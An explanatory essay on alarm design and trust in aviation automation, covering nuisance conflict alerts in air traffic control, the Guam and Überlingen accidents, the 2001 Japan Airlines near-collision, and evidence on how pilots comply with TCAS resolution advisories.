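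Allendoerfer and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion, based on earlier research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid that is right less than 70% of the time. They argued that the alerts would have to improve dramatically before anyone could say that they significantly helped controllers maintain safety. This seems too strong, because an alert about a conflict that the controller is already solving is redundant but not wrong. Ruskin and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that put the threshold at about 67%, but they repeat its authors' caution that no one figure suits every kind of work.

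### Is there a "cry wolf" effect?

The danger is that people who hear too many useless alarms will ignore the one that matters. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect and have found it in other fields. In one study that Allendoerfer and colleagues cite, anaesthetists acted on only 3.4% of the alarms in their operating rooms.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether false alerts were teaching en route controllers to ignore alerts. They used radar tracks to work out whether each of 495 conflict alerts was false and how the controller had reacted. They classed 45% as false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers were learning to ignore alerts, those at centres with more false ones should have missed more true ones or reacted to them more slowly.

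Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they were ignoring true ones, and they responded no more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the study covering 497 alerts at five facilities, also found no link between more false alerts and more losses of separation.

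Allendoerfer and colleagues at the FAA wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the algorithms. Yet Wickens had commented on the FAA team's analysis, and the two teams' results are more compatible than their recommendations.

They differ mainly in what they counted. An alert is false if the conflict would not have happened, and a nuisance if it is correct by the software's rules but gives the controller no useful information. Suppose a controller sees two aircraft converging and tells one to turn, and the alert goes off before the aircraft has begun turning. The alert is true because the conflict was real, but it is a nuisance because the controller had already acted.

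Wickens's figures imply that 55 of every 100 en route alerts are true, while the FAA team's upper estimate implies that 13 are useful. Both can be right if the other 42 true alerts concern something the controller has already dealt with or arranged in advance. The samples weren't identical, so this is only a consistency check, but it agrees with the evidence from both studies that controllers often act before the alert.

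The "cry wolf" effect might be weaker in the control room than in a hospital because controllers search for conflicts themselves instead of waiting for an alarm. Even a controller who has stopped paying much attention to alerts will usually find the conflict.

Wickens and colleagues did find that when the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were more likely to trust that no alert meant no conflict, but less likely to act when an alert came. This is a bad combination because these are the conflicts a controller is most likely to miss without help. Wickens and colleagues thought any changes to the alerts should concentrate on them.

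### What a few hundred alerts can't show

Neither study can rule out the rare failure that would matter most, a controller who ignores a true alert just before a collision. Allendoerfer and colleagues checked 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's database and found no operational errors. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent cases show no failures, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about one in 500 for 1,573 alerts. Applied to the 36,705 conflict alerts in the computer records, that limit still allows up to 70 failures in roughly a week at 22 facilities, though nobody believes there were that many.

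The Wickens sample is smaller still, with about 270 true alerts. If controllers missed one true alert in a thousand, a sample of that size would contain no misses about three times out of four. The comparison between centres is also limited because even at the best one, 28% of alerts were false. If that rate is enough to make controllers less attentive, the effect could be present at every centre and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

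Lucky escapes also look like good judgement. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did nothing and nothing went wrong. This definition would include an alert the controller never noticed, if the pilots happened to see each other in time.

Accident reports have the opposite bias, because they cover only failures. The NTSB's 11 investigations show that controllers sometimes miss or mishandle valid alerts, and a conflict alert also preceded the 2025 midair collision in Washington. These cases can't show how often controllers make such errors, or whether earlier false alarms caused them. The FAA team said only that desensitisation "may have contributed".

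### How the FAA switched off the warning at Guam

Just before 2 a.m. on 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 was approaching Guam's airport in rain with 254 people on board. The glideslope, the radio beam that guides pilots down to the runway at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, using their distance from a radio beacon. They descended too early, and the Boeing 747 hit Nimitz Hill about 3 miles short of the runway, killing 228 people.

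Guam had a low-altitude warning system that could have caught the mistake. But it had produced many nuisance warnings, so since 1995 the FAA had blocked all warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered only 55 miles, which left warnings active only in a one-mile-wide ring over the ocean.

The NTSB calculated that if the FAA had not deliberately blocked the warning, the controller would have received it 64 seconds before the impact. That is about three times the 20-second minimum that Allendoerfer and colleagues later estimated, and the NTSB thought it was enough time for the controller to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to prepare and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check him. It listed the FAA's blocking of the warning and poor management of the system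 as contributing factors.

Two years before that night, the FAA had in effect dismissed every future warning near the airport, true or false, without knowing which ones would matter. Nobody in the control room had an alert to override. A controller who wrongly ignores an alert makes one mistake about one aircraft, and a colleague may notice it. When an institution blocks an alert, controllers can't judge it, and its absence looks the same whether or not an aircraft is in danger.

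Individuals have silenced alarms too. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found someone had muffled a low-altitude warning's speaker with paper and masking tape. The FAA then ordered managers to inspect their speakers. Inspections are a reasonable way to catch muffled speakers, but they won't reveal that the software has stopped sending alarms to them.

### Alarms that control rooms still turn off

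Institutions have continued to turn off alerts or silence them, and IFATCA collected examples from its member associations in 2023. One European approach unit turned off conflict alert because technicians couldn't adjust the system to the different separation minimums in use there. A South American provider used a single alarm, which sounded like a ringing telephone, for everything from route deviations to duplicate radar codes. The provider turned off the sound because the alarm would have rung all day.

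Engineers also turn alerts off for maintenance. On the night in 2002 when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, they had turned off part of the system at the Zurich centre that was controlling both. IFATCA reports that controllers at one European provider reduce traffic during such maintenance, which is sensible because losing an alarm reduces capacity. IFATCA's paper proposed a policy of deactivating such systems only for work on them or when they are degraded. It also blamed poor configuration, saying that some units used the alarm to predict ordinary losses of separation instead of to warn of imminent collisions.

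Simple technical faults can make an alarm almost worthless. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2024 Cranfield University study by Diack, Blundell and Li, examined all 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system produced between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 (99.4%) were false.

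In 229 cases, the system predicted a collision between an aircraft and its own duplicate because it received the aircraft's position from both radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts and did not match the two. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Of the 57 that involved two aircraft, only two met the criteria for an alert. Diack and colleagues blamed the other 55 partly on controllers, who often closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, perhaps to reduce their workload.

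Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said they were less aware of the traffic situation. Seven usually just silenced the alarm, while the other 19 said they analysed it before acknowledging it. No accidents or incidents occurred, and the researchers suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts with the help of other, more accurate warnings.

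The West African controllers had a different problem from those in Atlanta. Their system averaged less than one alert a day, and all of them together saw only two true alerts in 11 months. It is hard to see how anyone could learn to take such an alarm seriously. The main cause of the false alerts is a software fault, which engineers can fix without making the system miss more real conflicts, whereas changing the look-ahead time involves that trade-off.

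### Which remedies look promising

The FAA has considered shortening the look-ahead in approach facilities. A preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that a look-ahead of 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without making control less safe. The FAA then ran an eight-week simulation with working controllers, who didn't know which setting they were using, and planned to publish the results in the first half of 2024. A shorter setting would be easy to introduce, but 30 seconds is uncomfortably close to the 20-second minimum needed for a response.

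Graded alerts are meant to avoid this trade-off. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed three levels. A distant conflict would produce only slowly flashing red letters. A closer one would turn the aircraft's whole label red and add a slow, low tone. An imminent loss of separation would trigger fast flashing and a high-pitched tone. Controllers could get early warning of possible conflicts without a loud interruption each time. Experiments in other fields support graded alerts, especially when people are busy.

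But mild alerts can still be annoying in large numbers, so grading alerts works only if the lowest level is unobtrusive enough to ignore safely. *Evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements* (2016) describes an FAA simulation of a longer-range conflict detection tool in which controllers complained that the excess of yellow alerts was a nuisance and a distraction.

Clearer sounds may help as well. Ireland's control system used the same four beeps for conflicts, low altitude and restricted airspace. In *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response*, Kearney, Li and Lin (2016) gave 77 qualified controllers a version that replaced the middle two beeps with a spoken word, such as "conflict". The controllers responded significantly faster to the spoken alert. However, they only had to mark the aircraft concerned on a picture of a radar screen, so the experiment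 measured how fast they recognised a problem. It also didn't expose them to a shift full of false alarms, during which speech might become irritating sooner than beeps.

The most useful proposal is probably to let controllers suppress an alert but bring it back if the danger grows. Allendoerfer and colleagues compare this to the snooze button on an alarm clock. A controller could dismiss an alert when the predicted loss of separation was 75 seconds away, but it would return if the loss came within 45 seconds, or if the alert was still active 20 seconds after being dismissed. Controllers could not dismiss an alert that was already within the 45-second limit. A facility could apply the same rule to a whole area, such as the approaches to parallel runways, so that routine encounters there would not trigger alerts but extreme ones still would.

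Suppression of this kind limits the damage from a wrong override, unlike Guam's 54-mile zone. But the second limit must still leave enough time to respond. In one of the team's examples, the alert returns 25 seconds before the loss of separation, only five seconds more than the lowest estimate of the time a response takes. Choosing a limit is also harder for low-altitude warnings, because every landing aircraft has to get close to the ground.

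IFATCA describes similar systems that already exist in two countries in the Americas. They first give a medium-term alert, which controllers can dismiss to confirm that they are dealing with the conflict. If the controllers' solution doesn't work, a short-term alert follows, which they can't silence until the aircraft are separated again.

American controllers have no way to tell the software that they are already handling a conflict, according to *Signal Design Handbook*, an FAA-funded guide by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025). Adding one would remove many redundant alerts. It would also create a record of which alerts controllers had deliberately dismissed, information that Allendoerfer and colleagues badly lacked.

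Controllers may be reluctant to create that record. They and their supervisors worry that if an accident follows a suppressed alert, investigators will blame whoever suppressed it. Many alerts also disappear within seconds, so ignoring them is often less work than pressing a key.

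## How TCAS began giving pilots orders, and who outranked whom before 2002

Unlike conflict alert, TCAS gives pilots a specific maneuver, and they have about half a minute to fly it. This works only if pilots know what to do when the maneuver conflicts with the controller's instructions, and until 2002 much of the world had no clear rule for that situation.

### Three collisions and a deadline

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and aviation authorities began looking for a last-resort way to prevent collisions when air traffic control failed. According to the FAA, the first designs were meant to work without any cooperation from the other aircraft. They proved impractical, partly because two aircraft need a reliable link to make sure they dodge in different directions. Later systems worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that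 they would raise so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop trusting them.

The solution was to use transponders, the radios that airliners and many private aircraft already used to answer air traffic control's radar. A collision between an airliner and a light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 added urgency, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, and the pilots could act on the advice. United and Northwest then added about 4,500 hours, using two aircraft each.

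Nearly everyone involved in the trials concluded that TCAS was safe and effective. But so few aircraft carried it that two equipped aircraft would rarely have met. The trials therefore probably provided little evidence of what crews would do when each crew's safety depended on the other obeying TCAS.

After a private aircraft and an airliner collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in American airspace. The deadline was the end of 1991, which Congress later extended to the end of 1993. European countries followed on 1 January 2000, with exemptions until September 2001, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report by Germany's BFU on the 2002 Überlingen collision. Japan's requirement took effect on 4 January 2001, 27 days before two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided. ICAO's worldwide requirement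 wasn't due until 2003.

### How TCAS measures danger in seconds

TCAS uses no equipment on the ground. It works like this:

1. The unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply itself usually contains the altitude.
2. From successive replies, the unit works out how fast the other aircraft is closing. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left until the closest approach, which engineers call tau, and it repeats the calculation every second.
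3. It also calculates how long the two aircraft will take to reach the same altitude. A resolution advisory requires danger both horizontally and vertically, as the FAA explains.
4. Above 20,000 feet, the traffic advisory comes when 48 seconds remain and the resolution advisory when 35 remain. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes.
5. The unit then selects a climb or a descent intended to leave at least 300 to 700 feet between the aircraft, depending on altitude.

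Suppose two airliners at the same height are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots. The time left is

7 / 700 hours = 0.01 hours = 36 seconds

One second later the aircraft cross the 35-second threshold and the resolution advisories appear. The traffic advisories would have come earlier, at about 9.3 miles. These figures are realistic, since the TCAS units at Überlingen issued their resolution advisories at 7.11 miles, 36 seconds before the collision.

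Tau fails when aircraft close slowly. At a closing speed of 10 knots, two aircraft would be only about 600 feet apart when tau reached 35 seconds, so TCAS uses a fixed distance instead. If the other aircraft's transponder doesn't report altitude, TCAS gives the pilots only a traffic advisory, and if the other aircraft has no working transponder, it gives them no alert at all.

### Why the design needs obedience

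When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link between their transponders, but each crew hears only the instruction for its own aircraft. The first unit to select a climb restricts the other to a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on the other crew. A standard advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Crews were supposed to react within 5 seconds and change their vertical speed with an acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, or 8 feet per second squared. With vertical speed *v*, time left *t*, reaction time *r* and acceleration *a*, an aircraft that starts level moves

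*v* × (*t* − *r* − *v* / 2*a*)

With 35 seconds left, that is about 710 feet. If one crew climbs as instructed, the outcome depends on what the second crew does.

| Second crew's response to "descend" | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Descends | About 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | About 700 feet |
| Climbs | Almost none |

Doing the opposite of an advisory is therefore much worse than doing nothing. A controller who dismisses one of URET's alerts leaves the traffic as it was, but a pilot who reverses a coordinated advisory ruins another crew's manoeuvre, and that crew has no way of knowing. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, warned in guidance that a crew that ignored its advisory made the other aircraft's TCAS less effective than if the crew had carried no TCAS.

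There were still good reasons to let pilots refuse advisories. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly, and an airliner carried only one unit. The FAA's safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, although it would cut the total by more than 90%. A captain who could recognise one of those rare bad advisories within 35 seconds would be right to override it.

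### What the controller could not see

TCAS advisories appeared only in the cockpit. The equipment had a function that could send them to air traffic control automatically, but according to BFU nobody had activated it by the time of the Überlingen collision. Controllers learned of an advisory only if a pilot had time to report it by radio. They normally didn't know which aircraft had TCAS, and ICAO instructed them to treat equipped and unequipped aircraft the same.

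Like the FAA's rule, ICAO's ban on controllers interfering with an advisory applied only once the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. Until then, a controller who noticed a conflict had good reason to give instructions, and about an even chance of choosing the wrong direction. Pilots were supposed to report "as soon as practicable", which they could interpret as after the danger had passed.

### Permission to follow, or a duty to?

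Most rules before 2002 allowed pilots to deviate from their clearance to follow an advisory. They differed on whether pilots had to, especially if a controller had just told them to do something else. The comparison below draws on the texts that BFU and Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission collected.

| Text | What pilots were to do | Which came first, TCAS or the controller? |
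|---|---|---|
| ICAO's procedures for pilots | Use TCAS as an aid, with "full authority" to choose the best course of action | Not stated |
| FAA circular | Follow the advisory unless it was unsafe or they definitely had the other aircraft in sight | TCAS |
| British guidance | Follow it at once and never do the opposite | TCAS |
| Joint Aviation Authorities' guidance | Follow it | TCAS |
| Japanese government circular | Deviate from the clearance only as far as the advisory required | Not stated |
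| Japan Airlines' operations manual supplement | Follow it immediately unless they considered it unsafe | Not stated |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Treat TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but follow its advisories unless using emergency authority | TCAS, despite the word "backup" |
| Flight manual for the Tupolev Tu-154M, a Russian airliner | Rely mainly on looking out and on carrying out controllers' instructions, with TCAS as an additional aid | In effect, the controller |

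The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow an advisory that was inconsistent with their clearance, so Flight International oversimplified when it summarised the guide as ranking advisories below controllers' instructions. But a pilot could easily have read "backup to the ATC system" and concluded that the controller came first.

ICAO's omission mattered most, because national authorities and airlines based their own rules on ICAO's. Its technical standard for the equipment did include guidance that manoeuvres opposite to an advisory "must be avoided", particularly when both aircraft had TCAS. But the guidance wasn't binding, and the Japanese commission thought few pilots would have had occasion to read it.

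The British rule seems the best of these. Pilots could disregard an advisory only if they had identified the other aircraft by eye and decided that their current flight path needed no change. This left room for their judgement but barred them from manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory, the one response that could turn a safe solution into a collision. ICAO's "full authority" let pilots either keep their flight path or manoeuvre against the advisory.

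### The near-collision of 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing out of Tokyo towards Okinawa. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Tokyo's other airport. A trainee controller was handling both flights under supervision. He had cleared the 747 to climb to 39,000 feet, through the DC-10's altitude. Then he and his supervisor both forgot about the DC-10 while the supervisor was explaining some earlier decisions.

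The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what happened next from recordings. The times are seconds before the two aircraft passed each other.

| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 | Conflict alert flashes on the controllers' display |
| 53 to 52 | Traffic advisories sound in both cockpits |
| 44 | The trainee, meaning to send the DC-10 down, tells the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet |
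| 37 to 36 | TCAS advises the DC-10 to descend and the 747 to climb |
| 33 | The trainee tells the DC-10 to turn, and gets no reply |
| 22 | TCAS advises the DC-10 to descend faster; the trainee tells it to turn again |
| 16 | The supervisor takes over and tells "957", a flight that doesn't exist, to descend |
| 9 | The supervisor tells the 747 to climb, and gets no reply |
| 6 | The DC-10's crew start pulling up |
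| 5 | TCAS advises the 747 to climb faster |

According to the commission's timeline, the control centre's conflict alert went off only three seconds before the first traffic advisory. Fullbrook (2002) reported in Flight International that the alert had failed to warn the controllers, and attributed this to software that couldn't allow for turning aircraft. Such a limitation may explain the delay, since the 747 was turning at the time.

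The DC-10's crew followed their advisory. The 747's captain heard "climb, climb, climb" while his crew was still reading back the controller's instruction to descend. He kept descending because he had the DC-10 in sight, had already cut the engines to idle, and feared stalling if he pulled up in thin air. He also assumed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account.

That last assumption was wrong, but the mistaken instruction might have worked by itself. The coordinator working beside the trainee thought that sending the 747 down would also separate the aircraft. If the DC-10 had stayed at 37,000 feet, the 747 would probably have passed at least several hundred feet below it. Following TCAS would have worked too. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a safety notice in Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin, reports the investigators' finding that if the 747 had followed its first advisory,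 it would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest approach, about 2,000 feet above the DC-10's actual altitude. The aircraft came close because the 747 followed the controller's instruction to descend while the DC-10 descended as TCAS advised.

Nobody managed to correct this by radio. The commission counted six transmissions between the conflict alert and the moment the aircraft passed, and each one contained a mistake, repeated one, or got no response. The supervisor believed the trainee had told the DC-10 to descend. He recalled that its altitude on his display wasn't changing, so it looked as if the crew had ignored the instruction. The crew had received no such instruction and were starting to descend because of TCAS. They reported this about ten seconds after the aircraft passed. The 747's crew never reported their advisory, because no rule required pilots to report an advisory they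 weren't following.

The two crews avoided a collision by eye. The DC-10's pilots pulled up although TCAS was still advising a rapid descent, and the 747's captain pushed the nose of his plane further down and passed underneath. The crew thought the gap was about 10 metres, the figure Fullbrook used, but ACAS II Bulletin gives an estimate of 130 feet (40 metres). Aviation Safety Network gives 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally. The 747's dive threw unbelted passengers, cabin crew and drinks carts against the ceiling. A hundred people were injured, nine of them seriously.

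So the crew that had obeyed TCAS helped to prevent the collision by overriding it in the last six seconds. ACAS II Bulletin nevertheless concludes that pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory. That is sound advice for the first 30 seconds, when the 747's captain made the decision that caused the danger. By the end, the DC-10's advisory relied on an assumption about the 747 that the DC-10's crew could see was false. The TCAS version on both aircraft, 6.04a, couldn't reverse its advice in that situation.

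The 747's captain first spotted the DC-10 about 40 miles away in excellent visibility, but seeing it did not help at that distance. The investigators considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement by eye at that speed and height until it was very close. This weakens the case for the FAA circular's exemption for pilots who have the traffic in sight.

Training had not settled the matter either. The 747's captain had probably come across the correct response to a conflict between TCAS and a controller without ever having to act on it. In 1998 he had attended a class that included a video about the risk of manoeuvring against an advisory because of a controller's instruction. But his simulator sessions used altitudes of 5,000 or 11,000 feet and apparently never included a controller who contradicted TCAS. The flight manual explained why manoeuvring opposite to an advisory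 was dangerous, but the manuals that crews used every day did not.

### Why Japan's warning came too late

The commission asked ICAO to make three changes to its rules:

- Pilots should always follow a resolution advisory, except in a few limited circumstances, and should follow it over a conflicting instruction from a controller.
- The procedures that pilots use should explain the danger of doing the opposite.
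- Pilots should report their manoeuvre before the conflict is over, unless flying it makes this too difficult.

These were the right requests, but the commission did not adopt the report containing them until 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision killed 71 people. Fullbrook wrote that the Japanese investigators would meet ICAO officials in Montreal that month.

The commission had published an interim report, addressed to Japan's transport minister, in June 2001. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), it proposed reviewing communication between pilots and controllers, improving controllers' training and studying how pilots react to collision warnings. These proposals were reasonable, but none would have settled whether a foreign crew should obey TCAS or the controller. The commission then spent another year on simulator tests, interviews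 and a public hearing. The order of priority didn't have to wait for this careful work, because American and British regulators had already published one.

Before the investigators had reported anything, FlightGlobal commented that whatever had happened to the Japan Airlines crews could happen to other pilots. Japan Airlines changed its own procedures so that TCAS advisories took precedence over controllers' instructions. But the safety of a coordinated advisory depends on both crews following it, so one airline's change protected its passengers only partly.

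An earlier request to ICAO might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. Within about a year, ICAO would have had to amend its procedures, national authorities to adopt the change, and airlines to rewrite their manuals and retrain their crews. But an urgent notice to airlines needed no amendment, and the facts to justify such a notice were available within months of the near-collision.

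## Rules and software after Überlingen, 2003 to 2026

In November 2003, ICAO settled what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions. This was 16 months after a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany while Zurich's control centre was handling both. The Tupolev's crew had descended on the controller's instruction although their TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the Boeing's crew had followed their TCAS instruction to descend.

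### What the 2003 rule changed

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, an association of people who run flight operations, gives high ground and a stall as examples of such dangers.

Controllers' duties stayed mostly the same. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller does not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The big change was for pilots, who lost the "full authority" to choose their own solution. In October 2002, BFU had asked ICAO to give the advisory priority whether the controller's instruction came before, during or after it.

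The rule gives the machine authority over very little. TCAS decides whether one aircraft should climb, descend or level off, and how fast, and it usually does so for well under a minute. In European radar data, climb advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds averaged 13 seconds, and level-off advisories averaged about 28. (One lasted more than five minutes.)

The pilots' remaining right to refuse is sensible because it applies where they have better information than TCAS, such as on whether the aircraft can climb without stalling. TCAS usually has better information about the other aircraft's path, so seeing that aircraft isn't a good enough reason to refuse.

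BFU still saw a gap in the rules. In May 2004 it recommended that pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory "nor maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense". The Tupolev had already begun to descend when TCAS told its crew to climb, and a crew in that position could think that continuing to descend did not count as manoeuvring against the advisory.

### Why TCAS didn't reverse its advice

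The TCAS units at Überlingen ran version 7, which could reverse an advisory if the first one wasn't working. If it had told the Boeing to climb, the Tupolev's descent would have become harmless. But version 7 reversed its advice only if four conditions held:

- The new direction would leave more space between the aircraft than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
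- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less. But the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the second condition blocked the reversal. Version 7 could handle a crew who had clearly crossed the other aircraft's altitude, but not two crews descending together towards a collision.

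BFU's data allow a rough estimate of what a reversal could have done. Fourteen seconds after the first advisory and 22 seconds before the collision, TCAS issued the Boeing an instruction to descend faster. If it had issued a climb instruction instead, and the crew had taken 5 seconds to react and then changed their vertical speed at the standard rate, the Boeing would have been at about 36,000 feet when the Tupolev reached 34,890 feet, the height of the collision. The two aircraft would have missed each other by roughly 1,000 feet.

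Version 7.1 fixed this by checking whether crews are following their advisories. If two aircraft are both climbing or both descending and one crew isn't complying, the software can reverse its advice to the crew that is. The crew that overrode the software then gets an advisory that matches what it is already doing.

Reversing an advisory still requires one crew to obey a sudden change of direction. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found only five cases in a year of European data in which a second advisory reversed the first. Crews responded correctly in two cases, too strongly in one, too weakly in one, and in the wrong direction in one.

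Version 7.1 also replaced a badly worded command. When an aircraft was climbing or descending too fast towards another, version 7 said "adjust vertical speed, adjust". This always meant slowing the climb or descent, but the wording didn't make that clear, and some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 says "level off, level off".

The rule took 16 months to change, but the software took much longer to reach aircraft. In January 2012, Eurocontrol was still preparing pilots for the new version with training material called *TCAS II version 7.1*. FlightGlobal dates the European requirement to 2015, 13 years after the collision. According to Duncan Aviation, an aircraft maintenance company, the FAA has encouraged operators to install version 7.1 but hasn't required it.

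### How often pilots comply

A study by Michalski and Drozdowski of Eurocontrol is the most detailed public evidence on how crews have responded to advisories since the rule changed. They used 12 months of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The recordings included advisories that aircraft transmitted automatically. After discarding those that lasted less than 8 seconds, they had 1,176 first advisories. They could not assess 144 of these, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, but they could assess nearly all the rest.

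They judged the responses in two ways. Under the strict method, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory. The second method allowed 5 seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic time for the aircraft to change its vertical speed. The table combines their results for advisories in both directions.

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend, strict method | Climb or descend, with allowances | Level off, strict method | Level off, with allowances |
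|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak | 61% | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 23% | Not counted separately | 4% |
| Opposite | 12% | 3% | 42% | Under 1% |
| Too strong | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Advisories | 270 | 270 | 759 | 759 |

Across all types, the strict method gave the alarming result that crews followed only 38% of advisories and went the wrong way in 34%. The pilots' and controllers' international federations repeated both figures in a joint reminder to their members, IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*

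The 34% is misleading because a correct response can be counted as "opposite". About nine in ten of these responses were to level-off advisories, which typically came when an aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and then slows the climb or descent at the standard rate will have removed only about 1,450 feet a minute by 8 seconds, so the aircraft will still be moving at about 650 feet a minute in the original direction. With allowances for this, the share of opposite responses across all advisory types falls to 1%, and the share of advisories followed rises to 55%.

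The second method records "no response" when TCAS tells a descending crew to climb and they keep descending at the same rate, although BFU wanted ICAO to forbid crews from doing this. The 23% of climb and descend advisories with no response are therefore more worrying than they sound.

Climb and descend advisories matter most because they require a real change of path. A level-off advisory usually goes to an aircraft that was already going to stop 1,000 feet from the other one. By either method, crews flew no more than about a third of the climb and descend advisories correctly.

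Not following advisories seems to reduce separation, but the evidence is thin. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the two cases where crews followed a climb advisory, the average vertical gap was 625 feet. In 17 cases with no response, the average was 297 feet and the smallest gap was 24 feet.

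In 84% of all the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so most crews who failed to comply were not disrupting another crew's manoeuvre. This may help explain why so much non-compliance has caused so few disasters.

Other studies give higher compliance. Eurocontrol's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017), which included a survey of pilots, reported that around 11% of advisories were not followed. Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013) reported full compliance in 68% of experimental runs, although pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration. These figures can be reconciled, because a pilot who starts climbing a little late and a little too gently may fail a strict radar test even though he thinks he followed the advisory.

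Some crews flew without TCAS's full protection. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode by mistake. On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS wasn't working. A study of how crews respond to resolution advisories can't include these flights, because their crews couldn't receive any.

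### Why pilots don't follow advisories

Eurocontrol's 2017 study examined why crews ignored advisories, which the radar study didn't. In more than 70% of the cases without a valid reason, the crew had the other aircraft in sight. The Japan Airlines captain made the same mistake in 2001. Pilots are more likely to see other traffic at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, but Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance was poor at high altitude too, so altitude doesn't explain the poor compliance well.

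Pilots also trust their clearance. If a crew know that they will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft, an advisory to level off immediately seems pointless. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay responding until they reach their assigned altitude. The crew may well be right about their own plans, but they can't be sure that the other crew will keep to theirs or that the controller hasn't made a mistake.

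Inexperience probably also matters. The European data contain about one first advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about once a decade. Almost everything pilots know about responding must come from training, which has gaps. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the 2017 findings on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that only about 30% of training covers advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude. About 5% of the pilots involved in non-compliance cases had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

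With allowances for reaction time, airline crews followed 59% of advisories, compared with 51% for cargo crews and about 40% for business and military crews. This fits the idea that training and monitoring help, although only 35 of the advisories went to cargo aircraft. European registration made little difference.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

If the most common fault is a slow or weak response, the obvious remedy is to let the autopilot respond. Airbus did this on its A380 and A350. According to the aviation news site 50SkyShades, it did so partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or do the wrong thing. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves.

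On the ten-step scale of automation, this moves TCAS from level 4, where it suggests a manoeuvre to the pilots, to level 6, where the aircraft flies the manoeuvre unless they veto it. The case for the change is unusually good because the rule already tells pilots to comply without debate, so waiting for them adds delay and little judgement. They keep the veto for situations where the rule allows them to refuse. If a distracted crew does nothing, the aircraft will now comply by default.

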